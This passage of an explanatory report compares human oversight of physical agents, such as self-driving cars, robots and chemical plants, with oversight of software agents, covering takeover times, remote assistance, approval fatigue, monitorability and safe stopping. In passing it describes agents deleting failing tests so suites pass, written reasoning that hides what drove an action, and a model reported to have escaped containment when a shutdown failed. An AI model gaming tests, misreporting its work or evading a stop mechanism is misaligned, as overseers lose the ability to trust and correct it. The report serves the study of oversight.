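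Fast software actions support the consequences view, although deadlines in software, unlike those on the road, are mostly a choice.

### How quickly drivers take over

The best measurements of people stepping in come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then alert the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about these handovers and defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake.

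Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in that time. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or from about 10 to 275 metres at the same speed. Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they are doing a distracting task and faster when the situation is urgent. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

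The average time drivers take to step in is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because a minority take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and one takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a 3-second warning is too short for the slowest driver.

Drivers also need time after they first touch the controls. Liang and colleagues therefore split the warning period into two parts:

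$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

In one set of studies, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over from an automated car, and the recommended warnings left an average buffer of another 6 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 120 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds. Recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers often test 7 seconds, but one study found that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. If a warning comes very early, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm.

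Two smaller simulator experiments are broadly consistent with these figures. Thirty drivers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took an average of 3.12 seconds to react. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, 20 people were ready to drive after a 4.5-second transition, and those using their phones were the least aware of their surroundings.

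Cars don't always give this much warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One car alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, so in practice the driver would provide almost no backup.

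All these drivers were sitting at the controls and received an alert. Someone supervising a household robot from another room would also have to notice the problem without an alert, so people supervising many other physical agents would probably do worse than these drivers did.

### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about the people who supervise automated systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise its central point as follows. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, and so is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

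Suppose a machine needs help 250 times a year and its operator responds wrongly 1% of the time, causing 2.5 failures a year. Engineers then improve the machine so that it needs help only 2.5 times a year. The operator now spends months watching it work correctly, gets almost no practice, and responds wrongly 20% of the time. Failures fall to one every two years, so the improvement was worthwhile. But anyone who assumed the operator would still be right 99% of the time would expect one failure every 40 years.

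The irony is therefore a strong reason not to assume that the operator will always stay attentive and practised, though only a weak reason not to automate. The cases left to the operator may also be harder than those the machine learned to handle.

If a Waymo car stops on a fast road in a lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained employee can use a tool to prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Regular training can preserve some skill, but it can't fully reproduce a real emergency.

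Mitchell and colleagues think that text agents have the same effect. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents can lose familiarity with the code they are supposed to review and struggle to fix even simple problems in it. Beginners may never learn to do the work well enough to judge it. However, much of the evidence about AI agents is recent and some of it is self-reported, so it is weaker than the evidence about drivers.

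### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises a driverless car without steering it. Waymo doesn't ask anyone to watch the cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a question, and the next available human agent with the right training answers. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle.

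Waymo's cars can ask remote human agents for advice, according to a letter the company sent to a US senator in February 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. The software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies, and it can reject the advice. Waymo says remote advice isn't meant to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do alone.

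The collision with a child in Santa Monica illustrates this division of labour. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child. A remote agent in Michigan had no role in the seconds when the collision could still have been avoided. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

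Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 human agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need help. If each ride led to one question that took 30 seconds to answer, the average remote agent would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. With three questions per ride, it would be 51 minutes, and cars would often have to wait at busy times. Waymo treats the number of questions as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven self-driving companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

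Delay in the connection has attracted more attention. For Waymo, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.5 in the longer. The delay matters much less when staff answer a question from a car waiting at the side of the road than it would if they were steering, because they take far longer to make a judgement than the signal takes to travel.

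### A school bus in Austin

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a remote agent had enough time but still gave the wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic from both directions to stop.

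An empty Waymo car coming toward a school bus from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before a human agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, but there was no crash.

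Nobody had to rush this decision. The car was empty and had stopped where it should, so another minute of waiting would have done very little harm. The failure came at the second step of the time budget, understanding. The mistaken answer also made the situation worse, because without it the car might have stayed where it was.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a short delay wouldn't explain the agent's answer.

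The working conditions may be more relevant. Waymo's agents join situations they haven't been watching, and Waymo measures their speed as well as their accuracy, which could encourage quick answers. But Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which is a strong incentive to be careful. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The way the car used the answer matters too. Suppose that its software was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

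$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

That chance is far too high to justify driving past children. The car should have waited or sent the question to a second agent. Waymo hasn't published either of these percentages, though. If the software had been only 50% sure, the same answer would have reduced the chance to 2%. Even then, a wrong "No" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only waste a minute.

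All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when the car can check the advice itself. If a human agent suggests a path that crosses a cyclist's, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the software sends a question because it can't resolve a situation, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

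Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier to update their software for school buses. The Austin case shows why a remote person is a poor substitute for fixing such a fault, because the person can repeat the error that the software was about to avoid.

### Approval fatigue

People who oversee text agents often have enough time for any one decision, but too many decisions to make. If a coding agent asks for permission 200 times a day and its user spends 30 seconds on each request, reviewing them takes 100 minutes. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so by the afternoon the user may be clicking "approve" without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Careful checks also slow down the user's own work.

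People who oversee machines may also stop paying attention, as with the infusion pump alerts that hospital staff can override and nearly always do. But a high approval rate doesn't in itself prove that people have stopped paying attention, since a very reliable agent's actions should nearly always be approved.

Studies that Mitchell and colleagues collect give better evidence that reviewers miss errors, and some reasons why:

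- Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.
- People who use chatbots mistake fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, for accuracy.
- People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they have formed their own.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and don't estimate what share of errors reviewers miss. That share surely varies with the task. A manager may easily spot a $50,000 refund for a pair of shoes but miss a subtle security flaw in 2,000 lines of code.

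Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could get worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confidently worded and easy to skim, training will favour such outputs, which will be harder to review critically. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not a measured effect.

One remedy is for agents to request approval less often. If the coding agent needed permission only for the 20 most consequential actions, its user could spend five minutes on each in the same 100 minutes. But someone would have to choose those actions in advance. Other proposals include grouping related actions for a single review, having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, and rotating reviewers between tasks. Automated checks can handle anything that doesn't need judgement, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit.

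Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the problem will fade as users learn how far to trust agents, though some people expect this because it happened with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a result for the user to assess, whereas an agent needs someone to keep track of a whole sequence of actions as it happens. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. This second point is debatable, since better agents may also make fewer of the errors that reviewers have to catch.

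Lawmakers have mostly assumed that oversight is possible. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems, interpret their output and override them. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach badly suited to agents that companies intend to run largely without people.

### What an overseer can read

Even an alert reviewer with unlimited time needs evidence of what an agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), people can examine the system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. Agents that act on the physical world leave very different evidence from agents that work on text and documents.

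| Question | Text agent | Physical agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | A log of requests to other programs and their results | Video, positions, speeds and forces |
| What was it trying to do? | Often a written plan and reasoning | Sometimes a planned path, rarely an explanation in words |
| Who else can see it? | Often only the company and the services the agent used | Anyone nearby, and other people's cameras |

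A text agent's written reasoning is its biggest advantage for oversight. Before they act, many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will escape notice. If an agent writes that it will delete failing tests so that the test suite passes, a reviewer can stop it first.

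An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its action, and its report can conceal a failure. Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what advanced models will do, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The log of requests is harder to misread because it records what the agent did rather than how the agent described it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the log with the agent's description.

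Logs have a different weakness, because each entry can look reasonable when the overall pattern isn't. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they pushed for them and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A manager reviewing the discounts one by one might have approved most of them, and would have needed the month's accounts to see that the shop was losing money. A later version did much better with improved oversight tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO". But when the same system ran a shop at *The Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

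A robot's records are harder to read than a text agent's. An arm with seven joints that records each joint's angle 100 times a second produces 42,000 numbers a minute, which mean little to a supervisor. Video is far easier to follow. People watching it are good at noticing that a car is drifting or that a robot has dropped something, but less good at telling what a movement is for. When a robot picks up a knife, the first second of video may look the same whether the robot is about to put the knife in a drawer or hand it to a small child.

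Some physical agents can show an overseer what they plan to do. Zoox, a self-driving company owned by Amazon, says its remote staff can see what the car's software detects and what it plans to do next. An overseer can compare the planned path with the road, even without the reasons for it. A robot that uses a language model to plan its steps can also show them in words, but the list won't indicate that the robot's grip is too weak for a wet plate. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may have no separate plan to show.

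Physical agents are easier to investigate after the event because outsiders can often check what happened. The school bus in Austin had cameras on its stop arms, and the NTSB used video to reconstruct the order in which vehicles passed. The Medicare breach, by contrast, came to light only through OpenAI's own records. But outside cameras help investigators more than they help anyone trying to step in at the time.

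### Measuring the people who step in

The evidence favours the physics view when a person has only a few seconds to step in, because drivers often can't react that fast and a text agent can usually wait. When there is more time, it favours the consequences view, because the Austin agent overseeing a car and a tired programmer overseeing code can both approve the wrong thing.

Companies could find out how often this happens by planting known errors. If a hospital hid 50 wrong doses among the orders its agent drafted, and physicians caught 40, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. The hospital would have to block the planted orders before they reached a patient. It could also check whether the rate fell late in a shift or as the number of approvals rose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, but warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and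 that employers could use the results against reviewers.

Waymo could do the same with recorded scenes of school buses. It could also publish how many questions its cars send per 1,000 miles, how many answers are wrong, and how often a wrong answer changes what a car does. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how common lapses like the one in Austin are.

An experiment could separate the effect of time from the effect of the kind of agent. Researchers would plant errors of similar difficulty in a text agent's work and in a robot's, then give trained supervisors five seconds, one minute or unlimited time to catch them. If catch rates depended mostly on the time allowed, the consequences view would be right. If supervisors still missed more of the robot's errors when they had an hour to study a recording they could pause, the case for the physics view would be stronger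 than if it rested on deadlines alone, because the robot's behaviour would be harder to understand as well as faster. If simple automatic checks beat the supervisors at every time limit, that would support the protection view that it is better to use mechanisms that don't depend on anyone's attention.

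## Whether the agent can be stopped safely

Stopping an agent can do harm, even when a person or a monitoring program decides in time that it should stop. Holders of the physics view expect this mainly from machines, because things keep moving, falling or heating up after the computer has stopped. Holders of the protection view reply that engineers have long designed machines to stop safely, while few office agents have had the same attention. On the consequences view, whether a stop is safe depends on the condition in which the agent leaves its task.

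Pausing an agent that works on documents is usually harmless. If a manager pauses one halfway through a letter, the draft stays as it is until someone finishes or deletes it.

If a stop cuts the power to the gripper of a robot arm holding a 20-kilogram casting, the casting may fall on someone's foot. A drone will fall if its rotors stop. A chemical reaction that gives off heat needs continuous cooling. As a rough rule, many reactions double in speed for every 10°C of warming. Suppose a reactor is steady at 80°C because its cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it. If somebody stops the whole plant, including the cooling pump, the reaction will produce heat about twice as fast at 90°C and four times as fast at 100°C, and the vessel could burst.

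### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. Some machines have one that never changes, while for others it depends on the situation or doesn't exist.

| Machine | If it simply stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot on a flat floor | It stands still | Standing still with the motors off |
| Gas boiler | The building slowly cools | Fuel valve closed |
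| Driverless car | It depends on where the car is | Parked at the kerb on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing |
| Delivery drone | It falls | On the ground; hovering works only until the battery runs down |
| Ventilator for a patient who can't breathe | The patient may die within minutes | None, until someone else takes over the breathing |

A simple circuit can shut down a boiler by closing its fuel valve, because closing it is right in almost any emergency. But a self-driving car that needs a safe place to stop has to recognise and avoid railway crossings, find a gap at the kerb and check that nobody is in the way. The software that does this may be the same software whose failure made the stop necessary.

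*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that factories decide in advance how a robot should leave each task if someone withdraws its permission to continue. Physical actions "are not atomic", meaning that stopping partway through one can create new risks. A robot fitting an engine into a car might let go and back away if it hasn't yet lifted the engine, lower it to the floor if it has, and finish the job if the engine is already resting on its mounts.

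Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A robot's permission to lift an engine might expire mid-lift, while the robot is working perfectly and nobody is nearby. Continuing the lift would be safe but unauthorised, and an emergency stop could be more dangerous than letting the robot put the engine down.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

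- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Brakes may then engage, but the controller no longer steers the machine as it slows down.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold their position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is only for ordinary pauses because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

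Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.3 seconds to stop when its motors slow it down (Category 1) and 1 second to coast to a halt when the power is cut (Category 0). It travels about 15 centimetres in the first case and 50 in the second. Category 1 is better for this arm as long as the motors and their control electronics work. Category 0 doesn't depend on them, so engineers can use it as a backup if the controlled stop takes too long.

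Neither category solves the problem of the falling casting. Engineers deal with that separately, for example with a spring-closed gripper that needs power only to open. A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely. It needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on a person beside it.

People also have to know how to trigger the stop. In 1981 a robot arm at a Japanese plant crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence. Posch (2026) reports in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but that Urada's colleagues didn't know this and could not help until someone switched the robot off. The people around a robot in a home, including visitors and children, would have even less training.

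### How far away a person has to be

A robot that works without a fence has to start stopping before a person gets within reach. Engineers calculate the distance at which this must happen. In a simplified form, it is

$$S = v_h(t_d + t_s) + v_r t_d + d_s + m$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $t_d$ is the time the robot takes to detect the person and begin braking, $t_s$ is the time it then takes to stop, $d_s$ is how far it moves while braking, and $m$ is a margin for an outstretched arm and errors in measurement.

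The arm above moves at 1 metre per second and stops in 0.3 seconds. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to detect someone, the margin is 30 centimetres, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a speed engineers commonly assume.

- The person covers 64 centimetres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm is still.
- The arm covers 10 centimetres before it begins to brake and 15 while braking.
- With the margin, the total is 119 centimetres.

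The arm therefore has to start braking when the person is about 1.2 metres away. If it moved at half the speed and braked equally hard, 0.79 metres would be enough, which is why some robots slow down as people approach instead of stopping at once. At its original speed, the arm would have to start braking 1.75 metres away from someone running at 3 metres per second, so a robot set up for walkers might still be moving when a running child reached it.

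If a large vision model took half a second to recognise the person, the distance would rise to 2.23 metres, and the robot could hardly ever work in a small kitchen. Developers can avoid this by leaving detection to a fast laser scanner, which doesn't have to identify what it detects.

The formula only ensures that the arm has stopped by the time the person reaches it. An arm holding a pan of hot oil at head height is dangerous even when stationary.

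### Valves that need no computer

In a chemical plant, many of the most important stops are mechanical. Compressed air holds a valve in its working position against a spring. If the air, the electricity or the control signal fails, the spring moves the valve to a position that engineers chose when they designed the plant.

A valve that "fails closed" suits the fuel line to a furnace, where the danger is fuel that keeps flowing, while one that "fails open" suits cooling water. In the overheating reactor described earlier, the valve that feeds in chemicals should spring shut and the one that supplies coolant should spring open. This protects the reactor only if the coolant can still flow without power, perhaps from a tank above it. Where neither position is clearly safer, engineers can choose a valve that stays in its last position.

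Engineers can decide in advance which position is safer for a chemical plant's fail-safe valves, because the plant has a fixed layout and a known set of chemicals. Stopping safely then doesn't depend on assessing the emergency as it happens. A household robot has no single safe fail position, because it might be holding a kettle, a baby or an empty box when it is stopped.

### A separate safety system

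Springs protect against a loss of power or air, but a controller can also fail while both are still on and, for example, keep heating a vessel that is already too hot. Plants with serious hazards therefore have a safety system separate from the process controller, with its own sensors, computer and valves. The safety system stays idle until a reading passes a fixed limit, then shuts off the feed or the heat.

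Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise dangerously once a year, and a fully independent safety system would let the vessel exceed its limit only once in 1,000 years. If the two systems instead share a pressure sensor, and one in 20 of the controller's failures happens because that sensor reads too low, the safety system will miss those failures and the vessel will exceed its limit about once in 20 years. Making the safety system's computer and valves perfect would barely change this rate. Keeping the safety system separate matters more when the controller is an AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail.

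A separate safety system can also fail if the agent can change that system's settings. An agent with permission to raise the pressure limit could disable the protection without touching a valve, so it should not be able to change the limits.

### The advice on language models in plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams, power stations and water treatment works.

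The guidance says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Its main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which might lead an operator to run equipment in unsafe conditions.

This advice is not legally binding, and it allows for AI elsewhere in a plant. CISA notes that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically run on business networks, further from the machinery, and may use data exported from the plant. The guidance recommends limiting active control by AI when no person is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

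CISA also recommends that operators set thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to conventional automation or manual control. This lets them stop the AI without shutting down the plant. For example, a water company could let a model adjust its pumps to save electricity, and return to fixed settings if the pressure went outside a set range.

The fallback controller must be able to recover from the state in which the AI leaves the system. If the AI has run the reservoir almost dry to use cheap overnight electricity, the old settings may not refill it before the morning peak. The threshold should therefore trigger while the conventional controller still has enough margin to recover. Operators who rely on automation can also lose the skills needed for manual control, as Bainbridge and CISA both warn, so they need regular practice.

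### Filtering actions while the machine keeps working

Stopping a robot whenever anything looks wrong would make it nearly useless in a busy room. A runtime safety filter lets it keep working and changes only the commands that would reduce a safety margin $h$ too quickly. The usual rule is the control barrier function described earlier, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$. It follows that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

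If the margin starts at 50 centimetres and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, at least 6.8 centimetres will remain after one second and 0.9 after two. This minimum keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

When the AI model outputs a movement command that breaks the rule, the filter typically substitutes the closest permitted movement. If the command would move the arm towards a stationary person at 1.5 metres per second when the limit is 1, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1 and does not change any sideways movement.

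The person's movement also counts towards the limit on how fast she and the arm can approach each other. If the limit is 1 metre per second and she walks towards the arm at 1.6, the arm has to back away at 0.6 or more. If a wall blocks its retreat, the robot can't stay within the limit by moving and needs some other response, probably an emergency stop.

All of this assumes that the filter's value of $h$ is accurate. If a camera places the person 20 centimetres further away than she is, the filter still calculates a margin of 20 centimetres when the true margin reaches zero, and it lets the arm approach at 0.4 metres per second. With a minimum gap of 30 centimetres, the arm can end up 10 centimetres from her even though the filter has followed its rule throughout.

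Engineers can subtract the largest likely error from every distance measurement, which works if the sensor is never wrong by more than a known amount. This doesn't help if the software fails to detect a person at all, because the safety filter then measures the distance to some other object, or has no distance to maintain, and allows movements that could hit the person.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader layer of checks around a robot agent in 1,000 randomised simulations. The layer checked whether each action had permission, monitored the action while it ran, and could stop it, start a recovery or hand over to a person. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through a task, it reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

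Simpler systems that only checked actions beforehand blocked unauthorised ones about as well as the full layer, but detected none of the violations that arose after an action had begun. The full layer detected 61.3% of them. Making it more sensitive would let fewer unsafe actions continue but interrupt more safe ones. These results come from a simulator, so they are weak evidence about the rates on a real robot, but they do suggest that checking a plan before it starts is easier than detecting trouble once it is under way.

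### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

A machine that moves to a supposedly safer place without knowing its surroundings can cause harm. This happened with a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

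*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigators' reports to reconstruct what followed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its wheels spun because her body was resisting the movement. The car detected this as a fault and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She was severely injured but survived.

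The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. Koopman points out that the name is misleading because the definition doesn't require the lowest possible risk. Pulling over often makes sense after a minor collision, since a car left in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. But this car was already in the safest condition available when it first stopped.

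The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian because it had misjudged the situation. Exponent, which investigated the crash for the company's lawyers, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and miscalculated its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car classified the crash as a side impact. Its bodywork blocked some sensors' view of the area near and under it, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A safety filter would also have failed if it had calculated its safety margin from the same incorrect data.

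Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their permission before moving again. Waiting a few seconds would probably have kept the car from dragging the person.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, the department said that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the movement. The law firm found that Cruise had meant to show officials a video of the crash instead of describing what happened, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

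### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

Requiring a person's permission before a car moves can cause problems when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars stopped during rides, and videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

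The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution that dates from Waymo's early deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

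The problem may have been how many requests arrived at once, rather than the total amount of work. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the 70 remote staff that Waymo later said it has on duty could have answered them all in 50 minutes. But if 1,000 requests had arrived at the same moment, the last car would have waited about seven minutes in the road. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long the answers took, so these figures only illustrate how a queue can form.

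Waiting at a junction can be safe for each car but dangerous for the city, because dozens of waiting cars can block a fire engine. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The trade-off is reasonable at a dark traffic light, which the cars can usually handle alone, but it would be much less reasonable after a collision with a pedestrian. A company therefore has to anticipate each situation and choose a rule for it.

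An earthquake could be far worse, with blocked roads, damaged phone networks and people who need ambulances. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. These two cases weaken the protection view's claim that engineers design a safe state into each machine. The claim fits a boiler, but finding a safe state is one of the harder tasks for a car's software.

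### What a halt leaves behind in software

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also be unsafe, as it is when an engine is half lifted. Suppose an agent moves $500 from one account to another by subtracting it from the first and then adding it to the second. If somebody halts the agent between these steps, $500 is missing from the records.

Database transactions solved this problem decades ago by grouping changes so that they take effect together or not at all. If the program stops partway through a group, the database discards the changes already made. A developer who uses transactions therefore lets the agent stop safely at any moment, which a robot carrying a plate cannot do. Qin and colleagues make the related point that a blocked action in software leaves "no physical residue".

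But a transaction normally covers only the systems that take part in it. An agent's tasks often involve several companies' systems, which don't share one:

- A payroll agent stops after paying 250 of 400 employees. If it starts again from the top of the list, it will pay 250 people twice, unless each payment carries a unique reference that lets the bank reject the second one.
- An agent is replacing the password to a shared database. It changes the password and then stops before giving the new one to the 12 programs that need it. All 12 lose access, and customers may notice within seconds.
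- A trading agent buys shares in one market and stops before making the matching sale in another. The company now carries a risk that it never meant to take, and the price keeps moving while the agent is paused.

The trading agent resembles a drone, because its surroundings change while it does nothing. The other two problems are easier to prevent. A developer can keep the old password valid until every program has the new one, so the agent can stop at any point without locking anybody out. Mechanical engineers can sometimes make a machine safe to stop at any point too, as with the spring-held gripper, but they have to deal with gravity and heat.

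OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system the company has built to stop its own models. The system connects every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research infrastructure, including those in which agents act during training and tests. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops, much as a fuel valve springs shut when its air supply fails.

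OpenAI can choose this default because an unnecessary halt mostly wastes computing time. An unnecessary shutdown of a chemical plant can ruin a batch, and restarting the plant carries its own risks. Software agents have an advantage here because people can stop them on slight suspicion when a false alarm does little harm.

Thirty-five seconds would be far too long a stopping time for many machines. In that time, a car at 50 km/h would cover nearly 500 metres, and the email agent that sends 100 messages a second would send another 3,500. The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they exclude the time people or monitoring systems take to notice the problem. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that the model has already started on another computer.

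A stop mechanism can also fail when someone needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI didn't happen in September 2026, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Chemical plants face the same risk with valves that may sit unused for years, so their engineers test the valves regularly. Companies that run agents could regularly test their off switches too.

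### Interrupting agents on purpose

Gill-Lakhowal proposes a test that would suit both kinds of agent. Testers withdraw the agent's permission at random points in a task and compare its behavior with the exit plan that people approved. For a physical agent, they also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. The equivalent for an office agent would be the time between the withdrawal and the agent's last request to another program.

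A company could interrupt a payroll agent 3,000 times on a copy of its systems, with a simulated bank, and count how often the halt left somebody unpaid or paid twice. Testers could interrupt a kitchen robot a few hundred times with water in its pans instead of oil. They would also need to choose some moments deliberately, because the dangerous part of a task may last only a second. In a ten-minute job, 300 random interruptions have only about a 40% chance of hitting that second.

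The most informative comparison would be between robots with a fixed safe state and robots that have to find one. If the second group also reached safety nearly every time, including in places where they had never been tested, the protection view would hold for general-purpose robots as well as boilers. Self-driving car companies could publish how often their cars stop in a traffic lane, for how long, and how often they delay an ambulance or a fire engine, so that regulators could judge a stop by its effect on everyone else in the street.

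## Undoing mistakes in files, databases and messages

After an agent stops, its owner still has to deal with its mistakes. According to the physics view, rollback is software's clearest advantage. According to the consequences view, that advantage ends once an outsider relies on the mistake. In the protection view, recovery depends on safeguards that somebody set up beforehand, such as independent backups.

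### What exact restoration requires

Suppose an agent updates a company's price list and gets the prices wrong. According to *Can You Undo It?*, people can restore the old list exactly only if three conditions hold:

- Someone saved the old prices in full.
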